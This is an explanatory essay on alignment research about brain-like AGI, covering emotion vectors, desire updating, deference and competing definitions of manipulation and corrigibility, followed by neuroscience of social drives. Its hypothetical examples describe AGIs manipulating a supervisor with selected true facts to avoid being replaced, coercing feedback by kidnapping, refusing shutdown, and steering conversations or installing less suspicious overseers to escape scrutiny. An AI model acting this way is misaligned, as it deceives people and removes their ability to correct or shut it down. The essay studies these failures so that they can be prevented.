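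The study also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions along almost unrelated directions, so a detector trained on the current speaker's fear would mostly miss the other speaker's. This seems to make the biological read-out harder to copy, because it needs one concept of tension to work for both Ana and Xiu. But when a passage described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the reference reactivated the original story-based vector for that person's emotion. This is closer to what Byrnes describes, where Ana's concept of tension applies to Xiu as soon as Ana's attention turns to her. Neither result tests his hypothesis about brains, since the model has no body whose feelings it could learn from first.

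The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that the vectors represent concepts of emotions rather than working emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no such reorganization in the model. A programmer who only wants to detect that Hugh is afraid needs only the concept of fear. The objection matters more for the biological read-out, in which the AGI must have feelings of its own to learn from. They also point out that a human emotion has no consistent signature in the brain and can involve different activity in different situations. If a brain-like AGI's concepts varied this much, a single vector might miss many examples.

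Sofroniew and colleagues say that similar methods could find many other concepts. Programmers could presumably collect 1,200 stories in which someone manipulates a friend and 1,200 in which someone changes a friend's mind honestly. The resulting vector would reflect the kinds of manipulation that people, or a model trained on their writing, already recognize, but an AGI might invent others.

Two other differences limit what the study shows about a brain-like AGI. Claude's network stayed fixed while the researchers analyzed it, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so a vector that represented distress in March might represent something else by June. The researchers also didn't use the vectors to compute a reward. If programmers rewarded an AGI for activating the "Hugh is content" vector, it would learn to have whatever thoughts activated that vector, whether or not Hugh was content.

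### Whether to keep updating the labels

The programmers could keep supplying new labels as the AGI's concepts changed, but Byrnes thinks this would cause a different problem. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he distinguishes learning that changes beliefs from learning that changes desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but keeps the same desires, while someone who tries a new hobby and enjoys it gains a desire. An AGI would have to keep updating its beliefs to do anything important, but programmers could prevent updates to its desires or allow them only in some situations.

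If the programmers let the updates continue, the AGI's desires will fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, if Hugh's positive feedback is part of the reward, the AGI might kidnap his family to force him to give positive feedback. If the programmers stop the updates, they risk under-sculpting, where the AGI's desire stays attached to the same concept but the concept's meaning changes. The *Notes* call this choice "the visceral reaction updating dilemma".

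Suppose the programmers train an AGI to respect Hugh's wishes and then freeze that desire. A year later, Hugh has another AI draft most of his decisions, and he signs them after a quick look. The AGI's training doesn't settle whether a signed draft is what Hugh wants. In Byrnes's example, an AGI that wants to be corrigible considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. Persuading them fits some of what the AGI associates with corrigibility and conflicts with the rest.

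A person in that position would think about it more and consult their moral feelings. An AGI without such feelings might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because a word like "flourishing" largely means "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they are partly checking whether it seems good to them. The same goes for "helpfulness" and "following my instructions". An AGI with human-like social drives could do this checking, but one with only a labeled concept of helpfulness couldn't.

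One commenter disagreed, pointing out that Claude models can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions. Their moral intuitions come from text and training, so an AGI might not need innate social instincts to have good intuitions. Byrnes had already answered a similar objection, that language models judge science-fiction scenarios well. He said the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those scenarios aren't really new. He expects AGI to bring changes as unfamiliar to us as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

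Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. If so, stopping all the updates at a well-chosen moment won't help. He is more interested in stopping only some updates, as he thinks human brains do.

In Byrnes's example, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he vaporizes a planet of happy aliens, and nobody would ever find out. Byrnes would refuse because imagining the aliens' suffering would produce real negative reward. An AGI whose reward depended only on its visible behavior would have no such reaction, and might gradually learn that harming others in secret brings reward. Byrnes suggested that human compassion survives partly because its predictors update only when other people are present, so people don't unlearn it when they think about others who are far away.

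He later decided that he had made too much of this. Stopping updates produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and doesn't by itself make anyone kind. In the Omega example, the reward function also has to respond to the belief that the aliens are happy. Choosing when a predictor learns can protect a good connection between a concept and a reward, but something else has to create it.

The dilemma is less severe for sympathy if programmers copy the biological read-out. The AGI's own feelings would keep supplying labels, so its predictors could follow changes in its concepts without anyone labeling examples, and the AGI couldn't get better labels by pressuring Hugh. It could still try to make people look happier than they were. With the interpretability option, programmers supply the labels, so this advantage disappears, and Byrnes says the dilemma applies. Deference depends on outside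 labels with either option. Those labels would have to come from Hugh or from people who check on him, and the AGI could influence all of them.

Byrnes says he used to keep rejecting one plan because of one side of the dilemma and the next because of the other. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that people would face even without AGI. His truth-seeking AGI would postpone part of the problem because it would think about new technologies before anyone used them. But he expects that thinking hard about philosophy could drastically change its concepts even if the outside world stayed the same.

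### Who counts as a person and who counts as a supervisor

The detectors that start this learning also influence whom the AGI cares about. Byrnes calls this the problem of the "moral circle". Even with good detectors for human faces and speech, it is hard to predict what the AGI would learn from them. People differ in whether they care about flies, and someone who sees bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300–800 BC, realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the Near East, which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues.

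The commenter who mentioned Claude also doubted that innate detectors have much effect on how far compassion extends. The commenter wrote that almost nobody objected to slavery before the 18th century, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. This overstates how widely people accepted slavery, but slave owners did see faces and hear voices that should have set off their detectors. The commenter thinks that compassion for distant strangers came largely from culture and deliberate reasoning. If so, programmers who want an AGI to care about everyone would have to pay attention to what it reads and whom it admires, as well as its detectors.

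A deference drive needs to cover a much smaller group, perhaps only Hugh, but mistakes about who belongs in it could be worse. If the AGI mistook a thief for Hugh, it would work for the thief, whereas sympathizing with teddy bears would waste some of its effort. Making the AGI extremely suspicious wouldn't solve this, because it might then ignore the real Hugh when he called from a borrowed phone to shut it down.

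Neither of the two simple circuits from the beginning of this section would be enough. An AGI that imprinted on Hugh, as a gosling does on its mother, might recognize him reliably for years. But it would stay loyal to him after he left the company, because it would be attached to him and not to the role of supervisor, which can pass to someone else. A circuit like the one for fear of strangers could learn to accept his successor, but it would also learn to accept an impostor who was pleasant for the first few visits.

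## Whether deference can be defined when human wishes can be changed

Even an AGI that always recognized Hugh would have to work out which of his wishes to follow, because talking to him can change them. Suppose Hugh has spent six months planning a system to replace twelve payroll clerks. The AGI truthfully tells him that when another company did this, most of its clerks were still out of work two years later, and Hugh drops the project.

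The AGI may have mentioned the fact because it thought Hugh would want to know. Or, because the new system would replace the AGI too, it may have wanted to stop the project and searched thirty true facts for the one that would upset him most. Most people would call the first case advice and the second manipulation, even though Hugh heard the same words and made the same decision in both.

A deference drive has to tell these cases apart. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes reviews every definition of manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility he can think of and finds none that helps him build a brain-like AGI. He wants what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition that still matches what people meant even when a powerful AI optimizes hard for it. He currently guesses that these concepts have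 no True Names, or none that would be useful.

### The argument from free will

Byrnes begins with how people understand wanting. Someone watching a friend reach for a cup of coffee can't predict each hand movement, but can predict that the friend will end up drinking. People explain this by saying that the friend wants coffee, and they treat the wanting as the start of the causal chain. They think of their own desires in the same way, so a mechanical explanation of a desire feels like a threat to free will. A person who learns that an empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hunger hormone, may feel slightly puppeteered by it.

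On this view, people call something manipulation when they trace an action back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, Bob seems to be the real cause. The ordinary idea of corrigibility works similarly. If an AGI disables its off switch or talks Hugh out of using it, the AGI's will seems to have replaced Hugh's. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like the result and "manipulation" when they resent it.

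But every human decision has earlier causes. Hugh's wishes depend on his upbringing, his sleep and what he read that morning, and an AGI that understood him well could predict the effect of each. Byrnes expects a capable AGI to end up with concepts that match the world closely, and its desires will depend on those concepts. The better the AGI can predict Hugh, the less sense it will make to separate the decisions that come from him from those that come from outside. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody asks whether the rocks are expressing themselves.

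People help each other despite these mistaken intuitions, so an AGI might too. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously. A young AGI could develop the same intuitions and do a lot of useful work before they caused trouble. He points out that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still plan lunar trajectories at NASA.

He could do that only because he would use physics to calculate the trajectories and ignore what the moon seems to do. An AGI might likewise keep an intuitive idea of manipulation but plan its conversations using a more accurate model of people that doesn't include that idea. Byrnes thinks people who get good at influencing others mostly make full use of the skill and describe it in flattering terms, as in the book title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

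A concept can have confused origins and still describe something real. One commenter defined deception without mentioning free will, as A telling H something false or incomplete, H predictably forming a wrong belief, and H then acting in a way that serves A. Byrnes replied that he had brought up free will to show that a good definition might not exist. People can be sure that socks exist before anyone defines them, but he thinks they should be less sure that manipulation does. His case therefore depends mainly on whether the available definitions work. The commenter's definition covers many real cases, but it doesn't clearly cover Hugh's, because Hugh may not have formed any false belief about the clerks.

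### Six rules for the same conversation

The six rules below come from proposals that Byrnes considers. The table applies each to both versions of the conversation about the clerks.

| Proposed rule | The AGI thought Hugh would want to know | The AGI wanted to stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Hugh's values as they would be if the AGI did nothing | Discouraged if the fact changes his values | The same |
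| Move him toward what he would conclude on ideal reflection | Allowed if he would have dropped the project in the end | The same |
| Make sure he still pursues goals in ways that are hard to predict | Allowed | The same |
| Have no preference about what he ends up wanting | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Avoid large effects | Discouraged | The same |
| Keep a range of other goals achievable | Depends on which goals remain achievable | The same |

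Only the rule against having a preference separates the two conversations, and Byrnes rejects it for a different reason.

### Comparing Hugh with a Hugh the AGI left alone

Harms, who wants AGI to have corrigibility as its only goal, supplied the most detailed definition. His formula scores a policy, meaning the AGI's whole way of choosing actions:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

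Here π is the policy and π₀ is the "null policy" of doing nothing. V is the supervisor's values, and P(V | π) is the probability of each set of values he might have if the AGI follows π. The function sim measures how similar the two probability distributions are, from 1 if they are identical down toward 0. Empowerment is how much more power the supervisor has under π than under π₀.

Harms defines power in a given situation roughly as follows:

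power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v is one possible set of values, and v(d) is how good an outcome d is according to those values. In the first term, the supervisor acts on v and the outcome is d. In the second, he acts on some other values, v′, and the outcome is d′, which is still evaluated using v. E is an average over many possible values. The difference between the terms measures how much the supervisor benefits from acting on his own values. In both terms, everything except his action responds to v′, so the AGI gets no credit for learning what he wants from his face while ignoring what he does.

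Harms gives the example of a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favorite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. If she ordered according to random tastes instead, it would be worth about 13.3. Her power over dinner is the difference, about 31. Perfectly obedient servants would raise her power to about 57. Servants who ignored her orders but always guessed her favorite would reduce her power to zero, even though she would eat pizza every night. The formula handles one case that matters for deference, where the AGI gives people what they want but leaves them no control.

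The values in the power calculation come from a fixed list that favors simple ones, so the AGI can't raise its score by making Hugh's values more random. But it could still change his values if that gave him more power. The sim term is meant to prevent this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hugh has a 10% chance of coming to value the clerks' jobs above the savings if the AGI says nothing, and an 80% chance if it tells him the fact. With one measure of similarity that Harms suggests, sim is about 0.26. Telling Hugh would then be worthwhile only if it made him almost four times as empowered, whatever the AGI's reason for telling him.

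Harms recognized that this formula was too strict, since it would discourage an AGI from discussing the history of philosophy. It would also discourage the AGI from protecting Hugh. If a propagandist would change Hugh's values if the AGI did nothing, the formula favors letting that happen, and might even favor the AGI making the same change itself. Harms suggested comparing Hugh with how he would be if the AGI froze for just a moment, which removes some of these cases. He has no formula that allows healthy changes of mind.

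Harms withdrew the formula because its power term has a separate flaw. The formula subtracts the second term, so the AGI can raise its score by lowering that term. In the second term, the supervisor's actions always match the values that the rest of the world responds to, whereas in the first they usually don't. An AGI could therefore obey people when their actions and values seem not to match, and ruin the world when they seem to match, as they usually do in real life.

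Byrnes objected that even telling people plain facts changes what they want. Harms replied that his rule protects only terminal values, the things someone cares about for their own sake. Under this rule, the AGI may tell someone that a store is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs and so change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then noted that he might have overstated the problem, but he still has no idea how to give a brain-like AGI such an abstract motive.

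The distinction also allows an AGI to steer people. If Hugh already cared about the clerks, learning about their unemployment changed only his plan, so an AGI trying to stop the project could freely choose to tell him about it.

Harms now trusts carefully chosen examples of corrigible behavior more than any equation. One reader worried that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that the AGI would learn one of them by luck. Another suggested that each instruction should permit an ordinary amount of influence, so that "teach me about philosophy" would allow some changes of mind but not a conversion. Harms liked this, but worried that a propagandist might pay the AGI to use its permitted influence to change Hugh's values.

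### What Hugh would conclude in the end

The AGI could instead compare Hugh with an imagined Hugh who had unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Influencing him would count as counsel if it moved him toward the imagined Hugh's conclusions and as manipulation if it moved him away from them. Under this definition, the AGI could teach him philosophy and defend him from propaganda.

Byrnes doubts the comparison always has an answer. A person might go mad with unlimited time, or reach different conclusions depending on what they read first, and some people might never reach true beliefs. An AGI following this rule might also refuse to shut down because the ideal Hugh would want it to continue, so it might not be corrigible. Byrnes also doesn't know what reward function or training would produce this motive.

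A commenter described a related proposal from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. The AGI would imagine the future Hugh that each possible action would produce, and would take an action only if those future Hughs approved of it on the whole. Suppose an advertisement could persuade anyone to fill the world with paperclips. The future Hugh who saw it would approve, but most of the others would be horrified, so the AGI wouldn't show Hugh the advertisement.

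This works less well when no group of future Hughs is clearly right. In the commenter's example, one experience would make a person care more about cats relative to dogs, and nothing would push the other way. Giving equal weight to having the experience and never having it would move the person's preferences halfway. Other weights would give other answers, and somebody has to choose the weights. The commenter, who was not confident of having understood the proposal, thought it would probably fail for very superintelligent AIs if they deferred only to future humans. It might still be good enough if people could hand over to a trustworthy AI before AIs became that capable.

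### Agency, motives and side effects

Demski has explored Vingean agency, the idea that something is an agent if an observer can predict its results better than its actions. A chess novice, for example, can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves. The definition doesn't require an uncaused will, and it lets agency depend on the observer's limits. Temperature is similar, since an observer who could track every molecule wouldn't need it. Byrnes accepts that the definition may identify agents, but it doesn't protect their goals. If an AGI brainwashed Hugh into wanting paperclips and he then made a clever plan to produce them, he would still be a Vingean agent.

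The rule against having a preference about Hugh's wishes addresses the problem in the second conversation, where the AGI chose its words to get a particular decision. Byrnes says this rule fits ordinary intuitions well. But his truth-seeking AGI would have to explain strange conclusions to people, and he doubts that it could do this without caring whether they understood. It would have to notice their confusion and keep trying new explanations, which means optimizing for what they believe, and what people believe affects what they want.

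Two commenters tried to narrow the rule. One suggested that the AGI should aim for people to understand its evidence fully, without caring what they then concluded. It would check that Hugh understood the unemployment figures, but wouldn't raise them again if he understood them and still kept the project. The other would let the AGI influence beliefs only in permitted ways, such as answering Hugh's question without considering what he might do with the answer. If the AGI was worried about his plan, it could leave an open note explaining why.

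These rules seem more promising than the others because they distinguish between the two conversations and still allow teaching. They don't fully specify how the AGI should choose what to explain. Hugh may have time for only three of the thirty facts, so the AGI needs some idea of which ones matter to him. The programmers would also have to make it care about his understanding but not his decision, and Byrnes's available methods work best for simpler motives.

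Limiting the AGI's impact doesn't help much, because good advice can also have large effects. Dropping the project saves twelve jobs regardless of why the AGI spoke. Attainable utility preservation, a more specific version, penalizes an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. It might discourage the AGI from destroying Hugh's files, since that would put many goals out of reach, but the same goals are achievable after both conversations. Byrnes adds that such proposals treat people as free to choose among their options. Hugh could still finish the project, but an AGI that understood him well would know he won't.

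*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a version of attainable utility preservation with four other parts, including separate ones for deference and truthfulness. Keeping them separate makes sense because limiting side effects does not prevent lying. But Hugh's second conversation contained no lies, so requiring truthfulness in the ordinary sense would not rule it out.

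### Rescuing the ordinary idea

Harms thinks Byrnes rejects too much of the ordinary idea of wanting. Control theory, the mathematics of systems such as thermostats, can describe what a system is aiming for without appealing to anything mysterious. A thermostat set to 20°C measures how far the room is from that temperature and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers can also explain how it came to have that aim. Harms believes that much of what people ordinarily mean by wanting can be described in the same way, and that corrigibility can too.

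Byrnes agrees that a well-defined concept can share a lot with a confused one, and sees little point in arguing about whether they are "really" the same. He and Harms therefore disagree less about wanting than about corrigibility. Control theory can describe a thermostat set to 20°C, and the same thermostat after someone turns it up to 25°C, but it can't determine whether that person should have changed the setting. Harms's rescue still needs a way to judge this, which he tried to supply with the formula he later withdrew.

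### Goals inside one mind

Wentworth offers a reason to think a good definition exists, even though nobody has found it. A general intelligence solves a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones, so it may have many parts working on different subgoals. If each part could get its own job done by overwriting the goals of the others, the system would be useless. Any powerful general intelligence must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, and that people may already use it without understanding it. He admits the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", since it doesn't describe the solution.

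Byrnes answered with an example about a wet sweater. Someone who wants to look nice tonight has ten minutes to dry it, and a very hot dryer would dry it in time but shrink it. The part of the mind working on drying doesn't solve this by deleting the wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because minds don't really have such separate parts. The person attends to drying for a while, but keeps the larger goal in the background and uses it to choose between the options.

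One commenter pointed out that the drying goal wouldn't need to delete anything. It could just take up all the person's attention, and people do get so caught up in a subgoal that they forget what it was for. Byrnes said that people later notice the failure and learn from it. Another commenter thought Wentworth's question remained even if people work on one subgoal at a time. Someone planning to buy food might set a reminder, but something keeps them from considering whether to make themselves vomit so that they would be hungrier and buy more.

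One suggestion was that the planner works with a limited set of actions. A person planning a trip to the store considers "turn left at the light" but not "brainwash myself to want only to go to the store". Such a limit could work well inside a mind, but it is hard to apply to conversation, because the same action, talking, can be either counsel or manipulation.

Byrnes came to think that the argument suggests only the obvious approach to corrigibility, in which the AGI would keep Hugh's preferences in mind, drop ideas that would bother him, and feel bad if it upset him anyway. Wentworth may still be right that minds contain a solution. But the parts of one mind serve a common goal, which can be used to determine whether one part has hijacked another. Hugh and the AGI share no such higher goal, and Hugh's most basic goals are the ones that need protecting.

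### Changes of mind that Hugh would trust

Demski thinks Byrnes is too pessimistic, and would replace the concept of manipulation with that of legitimacy. *Legitimate Deliberation* treats legitimacy as the most general concept of good reasoning, with logical validity and coherent probabilities as special cases. In his reply to Byrnes, Demski starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle about how people regard their own future opinions. People usually expect their later opinions to be better informed, so they would adopt those opinions now if they could learn them. They make exceptions for times when they expect to be drunk or to have forgotten what they had for lunch.

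Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if it satisfies this principle. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. The same test can distinguish Hugh's two conversations. If asked in advance, he might say he would trust a change of mind that came from learning what happened to the other clerks, but he would be less likely to trust one that came from an AGI choosing whichever fact would upset him most.

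The test requires Hugh to judge an accurate description of how his mind will change, and he can't do this for every sentence the AGI might say. Demski's early idea for training is to combine a slow, trusted way of revising beliefs with a fast, untrusted one. The fast system would learn to predict where the slow one would end up. People would then train it on how their opinions change, without having to know the right answers. If it considered their feedback legitimate, it would value the information and have no reason to cut it off, but it could ignore them if it wrongly decided that the feedback was illegitimate.

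Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulating", but he thinks it covers a complicated mixture of things people want from conversation, so it isn't a True Name. Demski also expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. That would weaken one of the main attractions of deference, which is that it might be much simpler than those values. Byrnes has the same practical problem with legitimacy as with ideal reflection, because he can't install in an AGI a desire for people to quickly reach the conclusions they would have reached slowly.

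### Letting the supervisor draw the line

Herd accepts that there is no sharp line between help and manipulation, and that the problem is "not solvable in the limit", but he thinks people can solve it well enough. Hugh could tell the AGI not to influence him in any way he would consider manipulation, and to ask him about borderline cases. If the AGI planned to mention the clerks because it wanted to stop the project, it would have to tell him so, and he could object.

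A commenter tested this with a hypothetical AGI that wants a future full of pink ponies. It might win people over to ponies in ways they wouldn't classify as manipulation. Herd replied that an honest AGI would admit what it was doing when asked. The commenter answered that the AGI might steer the conversation so that nobody asked, or arrange for someone less suspicious to be in charge. It could also choose a plan partly because an honest description of that plan would sound harmless.

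Herd was imagining an AGI that wants to follow instructions more than it wants ponies and uses all its intelligence to avoid manipulating people, while the commenter was imagining one that treats the instruction as an obstacle. Herd agreed that this desire is hard to train into an AGI, especially one that learns purely from reward, as Byrnes has in mind. Herd's solution therefore helps most once programmers have built a strong deference drive.

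They also disagreed about what would count as success. Herd said that if an honest, corrigible AGI talks someone into wanting hedonium, that person seems to like hedonium a lot. The commenter would rather judge success by what people think before the AGI starts persuading them.

Herd and Harms have had a similar disagreement about a man who wants to become someone who likes exercise, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. Harms worried that an AI that did what the man wanted might change him anyway. Herd thought the AI should notice the conflict and ask him. Asking is a sensible rule, but the AI would still have to choose how to word the question, and its choice could affect his answer.

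### Giving people more options

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed a target that doesn't require knowing what people want. His *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us".

Health, knowledge, money and influence help people achieve most long-term goals, so an AI could pursue these on someone's behalf without learning their values in detail.

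Cannell builds on a measure of empowerment introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its future, or roughly how many different futures it could choose between. Someone who can reliably bring about any of eight futures has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8, and someone whose actions make no difference has none.

Byrnes raised three doubts in the discussion of the essay. He wasn't sure that an AGI would learn a clear concept of empowerment, since he has the concept himself and still can't say how to spend a trillion dollars empowering a pet turtle. He also asked what reward signal would make an AGI care about other people's empowerment. Third, he didn't see how the formula would prefer giving a person resources to brainwashing him. An AGI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a man named Hugh on Tuesday, or it could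 spend Monday brainwashing Hugh to be more power-hungry. Either could leave him with more power for the rest of his life.

Cannell answered that empowerment would be built into the AGI's objective, so the AGI wouldn't have to learn it as an ordinary concept. He thought brainwashing would be inefficient because an AGI smarter than Hugh could create wealth for him more easily than it could turn him into someone who creates it. That may often be true, but it makes Hugh's safety depend on brainwashing being inefficient. The essay itself says that an AGI would use "some clever words" to push people toward greater empowerment, and might eventually want to change their minds in other ways. Cannell thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

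Other commenters pointed out that people often want to use up their options. They spend money on a good meal, or commit themselves to a protest, and an AI that maximized their options might try to stop them. Similarly, in one experiment with a landing game, an AI copilot kept the craft hovering when it gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment. Cannell replied that the game was too short to test his long-term argument. He agreed that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and suggested learning their short-term values separately.

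Byrnes returned to the proposal in 2026 and interpreted it as suggesting that an AGI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend this protection to people. He doubted that this would work, because an AGI that wants paperclips knows what it wants and only has to keep wanting it, whereas people are still working out what they want. Cannell said Byrnes hadn't quite described his view. He also wrote that empowerment "is not the absence of being manipulated", and that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He thinks any approach to alignment faces this tradeoff, and compares it to the choices parents make about their children. His proposal therefore remains a possible goal for an AGI, but it doesn't provide the missing distinction between counsel and manipulation.

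### Whether prosocial drives avoid the problem

Sympathy Reward avoids part of the problem, since feelings are easier to detect than manipulation. An AGI with this drive would consider the clerks' relief as well as Hugh's disappointment. But it would have a preference about his decision, like the AGI that wanted to avoid being replaced, and so it would also have a reason, though a kinder one, to search the thirty facts for the one that would make him drop the project.

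An AGI might also try to change any wish that made people unhappy. Byrnes looked for a definition of manipulation because he wasn't sure that Approval Reward would restrain sympathy, since the AGI could gradually shift the norms it was supposed to follow.

Byrnes considered doing without a definition and having the AGI learn to judge conversations as people do. It would learn that people dislike advice from someone with a hidden motive, so it would feel bad about steering Hugh. This would probably handle many everyday cases, but it relies on human judgments that the AGI could slowly change.

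A commenter suggested that the AGI should judge the whole path into the future, not just the people at the end of it, because a hundred small nudges might each seem harmless but together could look like manipulation by today's standards. The commenter thought an AGI could still be dangerous if it planned for its other goals in detail but checked for manipulation only roughly. Byrnes's optimist also expects the AGI to notice such a pattern and object, but Byrnes says he is "kinda stuck" on whether it would.

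Another commenter wondered whether an AGI could be virtuous without wanting particular outcomes, for example by promoting honesty in an honest way. Byrnes is mildly and tentatively skeptical. He thinks the climate activists who achieve the most are those who directly want climate change to stop, rather than those who mainly see activism as virtuous. If difficult work requires that kind of desire, an AGI capable of such work will sometimes have a reason to change people's minds to get the outcome it wants.

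A purely deferential AGI of the kind Harms wants would have less reason to do this, because it would have no wishes of its own about the clerks or about human happiness. But if its idea of manipulation were wrong, it could change Hugh's wishes and then carry out the new ones, even if they made him miserable. An AGI with sympathy would at least have a reason to care that he was miserable.

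## How much is known about the brain circuits behind sympathy, approval and attachment

Programmers who wanted to copy a human drive would need to know what triggers its circuit, what the circuit calculates and what its output does. Most of the detailed evidence comes from mice, rats, voles and monkeys, because researchers can switch chosen cells on and off in these animals. They often use optogenetics, which makes particular neurons sensitive to light so that light from an optical fiber can control them. In people, researchers rely mainly on brain scans, and each point in a typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

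Experimenters can use these methods to look for some of the components in Byrnes's hypothesis, such as a face detector or a reward signal. They would have much more trouble detecting a predictor that learns from an animal's own feelings and then, for a fraction of a second, responds to another individual's.

### Noticing another animal

The hypothesis starts with innate detectors for members of one's own species. Newborn babies prefer to look at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth. Kobylkov and Vallortigara report in *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) that researchers have seen this preference within minutes of birth, and that newly hatched chicks and tortoises share it without ever having seen a face.

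The preference may not be for faces as such. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) reviews evidence that newborns also look longer at some non-face shapes that are wider at the top and have more detail there. Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that no single bias explains all the results. They also describe recordings from young chicks that had never seen a face. Some neurons responded strongly to a face-like pattern, and much less when it was upside down or lopsided. This is good evidence for an innate detector in birds. The dispute matters less to a programmer, because even a crude detector would be enough to start the learning.

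The detector's location matters more to Byrnes's theory. He suspects it is in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from 222 neurons there while two adult macaques viewed 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, food and manufactured objects. The neurons responded more strongly to faces within 50 milliseconds, sooner than the face areas of the cortex do. After 60 milliseconds, a classifier could use their activity to tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

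The researchers then silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. The preference for faces disappeared, along with nearly all the colliculus's responses to pictures. The signals therefore seem to reach the colliculus through the visual cortex, which Byrnes believes learns from scratch. This fits his theory if the cortex supplies only simple information about edges. A model with fixed edge filters did about as well as the colliculus neurons, but the researchers had to train its final stage on labelled pictures. The macaques had also seen faces all their lives, so the experiment leaves open whether the colliculus's preference for faces comes from genes or experience.

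Learning can begin within hours of birth. Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, showed newborns one woman's face for a minute and then measured their brain waves. In the 11 babies with usable recordings, who were about five hours old on average, responses to that face differed from responses to new ones. The babies also responded differently to new faces and a chessboard, but faces and chessboards differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence for a face detector.

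The next step in the hypothesis is the social attention reflex. Byrnes suggests looking for it by locating a detector and then studying the cells it sends signals to, one group at a time. Researchers have begun to do something like this in fish. Young zebrafish come together in response to the movement of other fish, and Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022), in *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, traced this response along a circuit from the fish counterpart of the colliculus to the thalamus. Research in monkeys is less advanced. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, found one group of neurons that responds more to threatening faces and another that responds more to fearful ones, but say the steps on the supposed route to the amygdala remain unclear.

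### Comfort and rescue

*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most complete accounts of a circuit for comforting. The researchers injected a painful bee-venom compound into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself, and put the mouse with a cagemate. The cagemate groomed the injured mouse and licked the injection site. It did this less when the researchers added a local anesthetic to the injection, so the injured mouse's pain was part of the cause.

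The helper's own stress also affected grooming. A drug that blocks one type of stress-hormone receptor made helpers groom less. Helpers that could see, hear and smell the injured mouse through a divider, but not touch it, had more stress hormone in their blood than helpers that could reach it. Grooming usually tailed off within half an hour, but not because the helpers were tired, since they groomed a second injured cagemate for just as long.

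The circuit starts in the hypothalamus, where certain neurons release the hormone vasopressin into the central amygdala. Neurons there with a matching receptor then send signals to the ventral tegmental area, a source of the dopamine involved in reward. Killing the neurons at either of the first two stages reduced grooming, and switching them on with light produced it. Mice born without the receptor avoided distressed cagemates in a choice test. Byrnes worries that an AGI with Sympathy Reward and no reason to pay attention to people might likewise avoid people in distress.

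When the researchers used light to switch on the amygdala cells, mice also groomed cagemates that were in no pain, and made licking movements when they were alone. This suggests that the cells at least partly drive a licking routine, so "sympathy neurons" is too simple a label for them. In a commentary, *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, Fadok (2026) says the findings leave important questions about how specific the circuit is, how sex affects it and whether it tells us much about people.

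A simpler mechanism than Byrnes's could also explain the behavior. The sounds or smell of an injured mouse might alarm its cagemate directly, and grooming might calm them both. Neither step requires a learned concept of pain. Byrnes's read-out would be needed when the cue is learned, as when Ana hears over the phone that Xiu is ill.

Two other findings bear more directly on the read-out. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2019), Carrillo, Keysers and colleagues found cells that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it watches another rat get a shock. Byrnes's mechanism needs this kind of overlap, but he also predicts that a predictor learns from the rat's own pain and stops learning while the rat attends to the other one. For *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied twelve people born unable to feel pain. The twelve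 judged pain from faces about as well as other people did, but tended to underrate it in videos that hid the victim's reaction. An AGI that could never feel pain might therefore still recognize it in people. The result isn't decisive against Byrnes, because the twelve had felt many other unpleasant things.

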